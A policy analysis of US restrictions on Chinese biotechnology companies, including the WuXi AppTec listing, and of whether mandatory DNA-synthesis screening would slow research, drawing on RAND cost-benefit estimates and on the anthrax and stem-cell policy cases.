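A listing can hurt a company long before any ban begins. WuXi AppTec develops, tests and manufactures drugs for other companies, and American customers provide about 70 percent of its revenue. The Pentagon added it to the military list on 8 June 2026 with a one-sentence justification. Within weeks, customers had cancelled contracts or started moving work to competitors, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's ruling in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

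WuXi sued, and on 7 August Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing while the case continued. The Pentagon had claimed that a fund linked to a state-owned aircraft manufacturer held 5.32 percent of WuXi, but that figure was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. Greenberg Traurig put the fund's stake in the company at about 0.001 percent. The Pentagon had also treated studies in which WuXi appeared only as an outside testing laboratory as evidence of ties to China's defence science agency.

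Boasberg found that the Pentagon had probably misread its sources, but he did not find that WuXi poses no risk. In November the Pentagon removed the company from the list but reserved the right to put it back. OMB might also list WuXi on its own. Greenberg Traurig and Arnold & Porter both think the act allows this, although Boasberg wrote that a company must be on the Pentagon's list to qualify. Lawyers disagree about how quickly customers would have to leave WuXi if the Pentagon relists it. Greenberg Traurig expects existing contracts to get five years, while DLA Piper (2026) warns that they could get only 60 days.

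The effect on the supply of medicines is hard to judge. The court accepted that changing manufacturer can mean revalidating the process and making new submissions to the Food and Drug Administration. Greenberg Traurig estimates that the transfer alone takes 12 to 24 months for a biological drug, so some programmes must have lost time. But analysts in a South China Morning Post story, *Chinese pharmaceutical firms' cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* (Zhang, 2026), didn't expect Western drug companies to work less with Chinese ones, and so far they seem to have been right. WuXi's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 38.6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). However, the listing was in effect for only about 60 of those 273 days, and most of the revenue lost from customers who left in July would have come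 later.

Some of the harm would also have fallen on Americans. WuXi has six sites and about 450 employees in the United States, more than 1,000 American customers, and a plant in Delaware that cost about $600 million.

### Research money for countries of concern

In May 2025, Executive Order 14292, which also told officials to replace the screening framework, called for an end to federal funding of dangerous research abroad. The July 2026 policy turns this into rules for every agency that funds biology.

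The policy's ban on dangerous gain-of-function research applies at home and abroad. It covers experiments that could seriously damage society and that, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent federal body must first review any project that might produce such a result. This part of the policy is a safeguard against misuse and accidents, and it restricts American scientists more than anyone else because they receive most of the funding.

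For research abroad, the rule depends on the country. A laboratory in a country with weak oversight can still get federal money for potentially risky work if the funding agency assesses the risk and decides that the laboratory meets American standards, so it can qualify by improving its safety. A laboratory in a country of concern is excluded however safe it is and however harmless its research. The same applies to listed institutions and individuals working anywhere outside the United States. The policy doesn't name any countries, but China is presumably the main target. Four senior officials had until 17 November to draw up the list.

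Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, who gives the lack of "appropriate oversight" abroad as one reason for the policy. That would justify assessing laboratories one by one, but it doesn't explain a ban on all biology in a country. The policy's references to threats to economic and national security, as well as public health, explain the wider ban better. There is also a practical argument for the ban, since an American agency can't easily inspect a laboratory in China. A government that suspects it is being misled may prefer a simple rule to hundreds of assessments it can't check.

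The policy is lenient about AI. Scientists can use federal money to develop biological AI models, and even to design new pathogens on a computer, as long as they don't plan to make one. If they do plan to make one, the rules on gain-of-function research apply. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. This leniency means that safety depends heavily on the checks on DNA orders.

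The exemption for computer work does not apply if an entity of concern takes part. A university in Ohio could use a federal grant to train a model that designs viral proteins, but not to pay a listed institute in Beijing to help write the code. The model would be equally dangerous either way, so this restriction makes sense mainly as a way to deny a rival money and expertise. It may not deny the rival much, because if the Ohio team publishes the model's parameters, as university groups usually do, the institute can download them the same day.

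Nobody has yet measured the effect of the foreign rules. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports experts' fears that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, but they object mainly to the limits on gain-of-function research, which also apply in America.

### Data, machines and investment

The United States also controls what Americans can send to China. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 barred most commercial deals that would give Chinese companies access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans, but exempted federally funded research. In January 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export certain advanced machines for sorting cells and analysing proteins, partly because the data they produce could help train AI models for biology.

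These rules differ from the data controls that some scientists want for dangerous pathogens, under which anyone with a legitimate use could apply for the data, whatever their nationality. A rule on human genomes protects privacy and may deny Chinese developers some useful training data, but it does not keep virus data from an attacker in the United States. The export licences for machines are even less relevant to misuse by individuals, who are unlikely to buy that kind of laboratory equipment.

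It isn't clear how much either rule has slowed Chinese research. China has 1.4 billion people whose genomes it can study, its own sequencing machines and, according to the commission, a plan for a national system of AI training data. Export controls on a machine that China can't yet make could have more effect, at least until a Chinese company learns to make it.

Restrictions on imports are growing too. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned imports from BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and Shenzhen BGI Technology over ties to forced labour in Xinjiang, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026). In the same release, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called BGI a "national security threat" that collects DNA for the Chinese state. The ban also removes a competitor of American companies that make sequencing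 machines. Because supporters have different reasons for the ban, it is hard to know what would end it, since Moolenaar would still want BGI's machines kept out even if the company cut every tie to forced labour.

The United States may next restrict investment in Chinese biotechnology. On 22 October the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology to the rules on American investment in China, which already cover chips and AI. It would screen some deals with Chinese life sciences companies and ban others, according to *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026). The proposal would not cover licensing deals, in which a Western drug company pays for the rights to a Chinese drug, as Liu (2026) reports in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*. A bill in Congress would cover those as well. China has imposed similar restrictions. Since July 2026, Greenberg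 Traurig writes, a Chinese order has put outbound investment under export controls and security review, which limits the know-how that Chinese partners can pass on.

### When a listed company also screens its orders

Measures against a rival can undermine shared safeguards most directly when they affect a company that has adopted those safeguards. BGI is the clearest case, because one of its affiliates joined the industry's screening consortium. If OMB lists BGI Group and its affiliates, and if the act's broad wording covers synthetic DNA, as seems likely, BGI could pass every test that NIST devises under NSTM-6 and still not get federally funded customers. Its incentive to screen would then have to come from Chinese export controls or customers in Europe.

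This is a small problem for now. GenScript, a much more prominent supplier of routine DNA orders, isn't among the companies that Goodwin and Greenberg Traurig single out. The problem would be much larger if Congress or the Pentagon targeted the main Chinese DNA makers, which screen orders voluntarily and would then have less reason to do so.

Blacklists may also make Chinese companies and officials more reluctant to share information. The Pentagon's case against WuXi relied partly on its links to research at universities and a military hospital, so a cautious company might disclose as little as possible about its partners. Chinese state media have used the court's ruling to criticize Washington. The Global Times, in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), cites experts who see no factual basis for Washington's "overstretched" idea of national security.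 China Daily published *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026). Both newspapers would probably have objected to an accurate listing too. But Wang and colleagues at Tianjin University had already warned that American screening tools bring American trade restrictions with them, and a Pentagon listing based on a misread percentage makes that warning more persuasive in China.

Ending research funding has a similar drawback. An American scientist who works with a Chinese laboratory learns how it handles pathogens and who to call if something goes wrong, and the grant gives the American side some right to ask questions. Supporters of the ban can answer that this right is of little use if the laboratory doesn't reply. Nextgov notes that some members of Congress blame a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan for the COVID-19 pandemic. The origin of the virus remains disputed, which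 is evidence that outsiders didn't have enough access to settle the question.

### Whether dependence is the greater risk

Supporters' best reply is that relying on a rival is itself dangerous. The commission imagines a Chinese company developing a cure for cancer, which Beijing then withholds during a crisis over Taiwan, leaving American doctors to ration what remains. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP argued in a statement on the Treasury's proposal that Americans' medicines should be researched, developed and made in the United States (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

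The commission's real example, China's late 2024 cutoff of exports of two metals used in semiconductors, is less frightening. The commission cited an estimate that a complete restriction could reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent. A shortage of cancer drugs would do more harm than a loss of that size, because patients can't wait two years for a new factory. The worry about medicines is reasonable, since four in five American drug companies use Chinese contractors for some of their manufacturing.

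Beijing would gain little leverage by cutting off supplies of synthetic DNA. A laboratory that loses its Chinese supplier can order the same gene from an American one and have it in about a week, whereas moving production of a biological drug takes a year or more. A Chinese provider could still learn what its customers are designing, but the US government could deal with that by keeping defence projects and other sensitive work away from Chinese providers. Those that pass NIST's tests could sell ordinary genes to laboratories doing routine work.

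One of the commission's four principles is to work with other countries, "including China where prudent", on standards for biosafety and biosecurity. CNAS wants an international summit on biotechnology safety and wants the United States to declare which research it considers unacceptable. Neither sees a contradiction in competing with China over drugs while agreeing with it about pathogens. Officials could make it easier to do both by keeping screening separate from the trade lists, so that Chinese companies can adopt a safeguard without wondering whether they are also helping to enforce a blacklist.

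## Whether such limits slow research: screening costs, pathogen rules and stem-cell funding

The American measures against Chinese companies visibly affected their targets, but the effect of safeguards on a country's own research is harder to see. No major country has yet required every DNA provider to screen its orders, so nobody can yet measure the effect of such a mandate. The evidence consists of estimates of screening costs, two economic models that use such estimates, and studies of two older American restrictions on biology, both of which went much further than screening orders.

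### What a check costs

Cerles and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Sharkey and colleagues, put the cost of screening at about $15 per order. According to IFP, a typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so $15 would be 7 to 21 percent of the price. That is a lot for a seller with thin margins, but not for a laboratory that spends far more on salaries than on DNA.

Most of the money spent on screening pays for staff. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. A provider doesn't have to repeat the full check for every order, so if a customer orders 20 times a year, one human check costs about 70 cents an order. But a researcher who buys from three companies currently has to pass three separate checks, and IFP wants a single credential that all of them would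 accept.

The best estimate of how many orders screening would flag comes from RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026). People who handle compliance and legal risk at screening companies told RAND that, under new government rules, they expected providers to flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders and release 95 to 99 percent of those after a review. RAND concludes that providers would wrongly refuse 10 to 110 of every 100,000 orders, compared with fewer than one today.

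RAND expects this increase because providers would become more cautious. A provider that screens voluntarily faces no legal risk if it ships an order it should have stopped. Under a mandate it could be fined, so it would have a much stronger reason to refuse doubtful customers. This is a good reason not to assume that mandatory screening would disrupt research as little as voluntary screening has.

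Nearly all the DNA providers and customers ARI interviewed said that the biggest burden of screening today is not knowing what counts as good enough. Scientists can't tell which sequences a particular company will flag or which documents it will accept, and finding out delays their work. Providers worry that they are spending more than their competitors. ARI campaigns for a mandate, so it is not neutral, but the complaint is specific and believable. If it is right, a strict rule with clear criteria could be less of a burden than the present loose ones.

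University biosafety offices may have to supply part of the evidence when an order is flagged. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, suggests that providers ask customers when they order whether the sequence is one of concern. Customers who say yes and attach their evidence could skip the follow-up review. RAND estimates that a screening mandate would cost European research organizations about €69 million a year in paperwork and purchasing changes, and providers about €270 million. The cost of auditing providers is less certain. Mackelprang thinks most could afford audits but wants the government to pay for a proper estimate.

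### A worked example with 100,000 orders

As an illustration, suppose a provider receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 percent of them, and each flagged order takes half an hour to review. Reviewing those 1,000 orders would take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. At $80 an hour, including overheads, the reviews would cost $40,000, which is $40 per flagged order or 40 cents per order received.

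In a less favourable case, the software would flag 4 percent of orders and each review would take two hours. The provider would then need 8,000 hours of review, enough work for four or five people, which would cost $640,000, or $6.40 per order. RAND conservatively assumes a cost of €100 for each flagged order, or €1 to €4 averaged over all orders at the same flag rates. It notes that some companies quote only $20 for checking a customer.

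All these results are well below $15. The $15 figure may include identity checks, software and management, or reflect older methods. Estimates of the cost per order differ by a factor of almost 40, so it is hard to be very confident about how much business a provider would lose by screening.

The number of flagged orders is among the largest influences on the cost of screening. In RAND's model of a mandate, a 10 percent increase in either the chance that an order is flagged or the time spent reviewing it raises the total cost by about 9 percent. The officials who choose the sequences of concern and the minimum length to screen therefore have a large influence on the cost. Most of the 90,000 short strands that Integrated DNA Technologies ships every day would need only an automatic check, so screening them would cost much less than the $1.35 million a day implied by a price of $15 each. Even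 so, the potential expense makes it easy to see why the industry wants primers exempted.

Delay is harder to estimate than cost because providers rarely publish how long flagged orders wait. If each of the 1,000 flagged orders in the example waited three days, the average delay over all 100,000 would be 43 minutes. But this average is misleading because some laboratories would never have an order flagged while others would have one every month. Scientists working on dangerous viruses, including those developing vaccines against them, will wait most often.

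### Days to order, years to develop

ChinaTalk argues that none of this is likely to slow biotechnology, because ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years. Most of that time goes on failed experiments, work in cells and animals, clinical trials, manufacturing and regulatory review. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a drug programme lasts ten years and a provider flags its orders 20 times, causing a three-day delay each time. Even if all work stopped during these delays, the programme would lose 60 days, less than 2 percent of its length.

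The argument is less convincing for early research, where scientists design a molecule, make it, test it and use the result to design the next one. Zakaria and colleagues write that AI tools are shortening these cycles. The shorter the cycle, the larger the share of it a fixed delay takes up. A laboratory with a 14-day cycle can complete about 26 a year. An extra day per cycle would cut that to about 24, a loss of 7 percent. An automated laboratory with a five-day cycle would drop from 73 to about 61, a loss of 17 percent.

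Large batches make the problem worse. If an AI system designs 100 genes at a time, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a flag, there is a 63 percent chance that the provider will hold at least one of them. A laboratory that waits for the whole batch would be late more often than not, even though 99 percent of its genes pass on average.

In practice, flags cluster by customer. A company that designs industrial enzymes could order thousands of genes without a single match, while a group that redesigns viral proteins might get several in every batch. The group is a repeat customer with a known purpose, so a provider could check it once and approve similar orders in advance. The European proposal would let providers skip repeat checks on similar orders for five years. An automated laboratory that works on pathogens could still have trouble if its AI system produces sequences that reviewers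 can't interpret.

The AI objection is therefore a good argument for approving regular customers in advance, but a much weaker one against screening. Making a gene still takes about a week and the screening check takes seconds, so a laboratory that wants shorter cycles would usually gain more from faster synthesis than from removing the check.

### What the British and European studies assume

In December 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would avert £3.50 of losses for every £1 spent. IFP gives the net benefit as £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies costs of about £60 million a year and averted losses of about £210 million. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of the study. According to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), the minister neither endorsed nor disputed the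 estimate, replying that the think tank had presented its work to the technology department, which was still monitoring its voluntary guidance.

RAND compared three options for the EU. Its averages over ten years are:

| EU option | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Net benefit | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million | 1% |
| Condition on EU research funding | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million | 6% |
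| Mandatory screening | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion | 35% |

(RAND's summary describes €4.6 billion as the average yearly net benefit of a mandate, but in its detailed results this is the figure for 2036.)

The benefits are reductions in the expected harm from rare disasters, rather than growth or jobs, so they depend mainly on how likely those disasters are. RAND starts with a survey in which experts put the chance of an event as harmful as COVID-19 at 1.5 percent a year. It uses 1 percent for a human-caused event in 2027 and assumes that such an event would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. At a cost of €20 trillion, a 1 percent chance gives an expected loss of €200 billion a year. The €4.1 billion benefit is about 2 percent of that, because most human-caused pandemics would start outside Europe, would not involve ordered DNA, or would get past the checks.

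Nobody can verify the 1 percent annual estimate. If it were correct, there would still be an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without such an event, so a gap that long would be little evidence either way. RAND calculates that the mandate would stop being worthwhile if the probability were below 0.06 percent, but its other results suggest a higher threshold. The mandate's benefits in 2036 are 5.6 times its costs and are almost proportional to the probability of a large pandemic, so the net benefit should disappear at roughly 0.15 percent. That is still well below the experts' estimates, but the experts had hardly any past events to base them on. About 7 percent of RAND's simulations show a net loss, mostly because they use a low value for this probability.

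Preventing accidents accounts for about 44 percent of the mandate's benefit, although public debate is almost entirely about attackers. RAND assumes that screening would prevent nearly all accidents in laboratories without approval to handle dangerous pathogens, including those that follow a mistaken order. It is very hard to know how often anyone orders part of a dangerous virus by mistake, let alone how often this would start an epidemic.

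The British and European studies are not independent, and their results are better treated as one piece of evidence than as two. RAND adapted the British model for the European study, and Richard Bruns is an author of both. According to RAND, the European study was commissioned by Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening and whose staff cite both studies in their strategy for IFP. Matt Sharkey, the lead author of the paper behind the $15 figure, also worked on the European study. The field is small, and most people who know enough to estimate these numbers already favour screening. That doesn't make their estimates wrong, and RAND is open about its assumptions, so a sceptic can rerun the model with a lower probability.

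### A guess about research that leaves

RAND also estimates how much research a mandate would drive away, the part of its study most relevant to the competition argument. Private costs would be about 20 percent of the market for synthetic DNA and RNA. This includes indirect costs from legal review and internal bureaucracy, which RAND uses Canadian data to estimate at one to three times the direct costs. But synthetic DNA and RNA usually make up less than 1 percent of a research budget, so the cost of research would rise by at most 0.2 percent. From this and its interviews, RAND estimates that orders placed in the EU would fall by 0.6 percent, including both projects that scientists abandon and those that move abroad.

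The mandate would fail RAND's test only if more than 11 percent of current research stopped or left the EU, which is 18 times the estimated loss. But the estimate is a judgement about how people would react, and nobody has observed the reaction. RAND also says that it does not fully quantify long-term effects on innovation and competitiveness, so the model does not show whether a small early loss would grow as scientists and companies cluster elsewhere.

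Rival countries affect RAND's results mostly by reducing the benefits of a mandate. RAND expects about 65 percent of attacks to succeed despite a European mandate, mainly because attackers would order from foreign suppliers. In this model, a country that screens while others don't loses much more protection than research.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

Two American cases show how scientists reacted to actual restrictions. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, barred certain people from possessing listed pathogens and toxins. A 2002 law required laboratories that held these pathogens to register and secure them, and staff with access to pass an FBI background check. Many scientists feared that the burden would drive people out of the field.

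*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010, PNAS) examines the scientific literature for signs that the laws had harmed research. It tracks papers, authors and collaborations in research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws, and compares them with those in research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not on the restricted list.

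Most of the study's measures of anthrax and Ebola research rose after 2002, with more papers each year, more authors and more newcomers. The networks of institutions that published together also grew, and research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper laboratories.

However, each million dollars of American research funding produced far fewer papers than before, and Dias and colleagues estimate that the cost of this research rose two- to fivefold. Authors also entered and left the field faster, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

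The study found no general move abroad. American scientists wrote more papers on Ebola with foreign colleagues. Foreign collaboration on anthrax shrank in work that didn't require live, virulent bacteria, even though the new rules should have affected that work least. Universities may have been cautious about any anthrax research, or the partners may have changed. Co-authorship is also an indirect measure. If a scientist gave up a project because of the paperwork, or a foreign laboratory started the same project alone, it wouldn't appear as a lost collaboration.

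The biggest difficulty is that the government greatly increased biodefence spending at the same time as it introduced the rules. The extra money probably explains most of the growth in papers and authors, and may have hidden a decline that the rules would otherwise have caused. It could also explain much of the fall in productivity. If a field's funding rises sixfold and its number of papers doubles, the cost per paper triples even if the security rules cost nothing. Some of the money goes on new buildings, some on vaccine development that produces few papers, and some to people still learning to work with the organism. Comparison with *Klebsiella* helps account for general trends in publishing but not for the effect of the extra money, because research on *Klebsiella* had no similar increase in funding.

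The case shows that a country can expand a field under heavy security rules if it is willing to pay, but we can't tell from it how much of the lost productivity the rules caused.

### Stem cells after August 2001

The other restriction, which was unrelated to security, was on federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited this funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. Because the policy applied only in the United States, scientists in other countries provide a natural comparison.

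In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used citations to trace how scientists built on earlier work in the field. They compared the United States with other countries before and after the policy to estimate how much research Americans would have produced without it. This design, known as difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected all the countries, such as growing excitement about stem cells.

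American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 percent short of its forecast level, which doesn't mean that existing research shrank by that much. Most of the gap arose between 2001 and 2003, and it narrowed well before President Barack Obama lifted the funding restriction in 2009.

Furman and colleagues attribute the recovery, which was uneven, to scientists at elite American institutions and to Americans who worked with foreign partners. Famous universities could raise private money and set up separate laboratories for work the government wouldn't fund, but scientists at less wealthy universities often didn't have that option. Foreign collaborators had access to newer cell lines and to money without the American conditions. Some of the work therefore shifted abroad, though American scientists often stayed involved.

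Other things could explain part of the gap. Britain, Singapore and other countries strongly supported stem-cell research in the same years, so America's relative position might have slipped anyway. An American foundation also held broad US patents on embryonic stem cells, and scientists complained about its licensing terms. The recovery is even harder to attribute, because California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, a state measure that was not part of any congressional plan to offset the federal policy.

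Even so, this is the best evidence for the competition argument from either case. A restriction that left the research legal still reduced one country's output relative to its rivals within about two years, though the reduction was temporary.

### A check, a licence and a ban

The pathogen rules and the stem-cell funding limits both differ greatly from a check on a DNA order. Most buyers of synthetic DNA have to do almost nothing to pass a sequence check. If the software flags an order, the customer supplies some evidence and usually gets the DNA. A laboratory licensed to hold a dangerous pathogen always has to keep its stocks secure and its inventory up to date, and make sure that everyone with access has clearance, whether or not anything suspicious happens. A scientist can't satisfy a funding ban by being careful, and has to find other money or give up the project.

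The stem-cell study's figure of 35 to 40 percent does not show that mandatory screening would do more harm than good, even though it exceeds RAND's limit of 11 percent. The Bush policy withdrew the field's most important source of money from new cell lines, whereas RAND expects screening to add at most 0.2 percent to the cost of research. The stem-cell figure also covers only one small field. Even if screening reduced pathogen research by 40 percent, and pathogen research were a tenth of European biology, the total loss would be 4 percent, still below RAND's limit. That loss would matter more than its size suggests, though, because a country needs pathogen research in a pandemic.

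NSTM-6, the screening policy for federally funded buyers, is a check enforced through funding, and a scientist can comply by choosing a listed supplier without abandoning any research. The stem-cell case much more closely resembles the July 2026 policy that ended federal funding for gain-of-function experiments and for life sciences research in countries of concern. It may also be relevant to AI models that refuse biology questions, since a scientist without verified access can't get the answer by promising to be careful.

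The finding about elite institutions probably applies best to DNA screening. A large university can answer a DNA provider's questions the same afternoon, while a two-person start-up might wait days for a review or lose the order. RAND also expects smaller companies and research groups to bear relatively more of the burden. A mandate could therefore make work harder for newcomers while leaving national output almost unchanged. The pathogen case suggests that funding can offset some of this burden. For DNA screening, a government could pay for shared biosafety staff or a free verification service, which would cost far less than the biodefence programme did.

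The stem-cell gap was worst in the first two years, when scientists had to find new money and work out what they could still do with federal grants. ARI's interviews suggest that uncertainty is also the most expensive part of screening today. So NSTM-6 could also cause more trouble in its first year than later, especially if suppliers are slow to qualify.

### How much of the competition argument survives

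Researchers clearly notice the burden of the pathogen rules and the stem-cell policy. With DNA orders, the people who notice it are mainly the small minority whose orders providers flag, and universities that have to document them. Other customers might notice the price. RAND estimates that ordering would cost about 20 percent more if providers passed on all their costs, although DNA is a small part of most research budgets.

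The American pathogen rules and stem-cell funding limits do not show whether foreign DNA providers would escape the cost of screening. Neither restriction applied to foreign laboratories, but a foreign provider that sells DNA in America would have to follow an American market-access rule.

There is some support for the claim that such limits burden research enough to move work abroad. American stem-cell research fell behind for a while, and some of it moved into foreign partnerships. Anthrax and Ebola research stayed and grew, with a great deal of public money. For screening, there is only RAND's estimate of 0.6 percent. Zakaria and colleagues argue that providers with little or no screening can attract customers with lower prices and faster delivery, but they did no primary research on how often this happens. Several researchers told ARI that American companies are sending more of their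 cheap bulk orders to China. This suggests that some customers care about price. It also means that orders were moving before any American mandate existed, so screening wouldn't necessarily be the cause of future losses to Chinese providers.

Whether the loss exceeds the safety gained depends mostly on the risk of a pandemic. RAND's model can be used to argue against a mandate if the chance of a human-caused pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is less than one in 2,000 a year. At a risk close to the experts' estimate, the loss would exceed the gain only if screening drove away far more research than anyone has predicted.

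NSTM-6 may provide better evidence. Because it binds only federally funded laboratories, researchers could compare them with privately funded ones before and after it takes full effect in October 2027, much as Furman and colleagues compared countries. They would need to start collecting data on delivery times, prices and refusals now. The comparison could still fail if providers treat all customers alike, because privately funded laboratories would then face the same checks. In that case, researchers could compare American laboratories with those in a country that has no screening rule.
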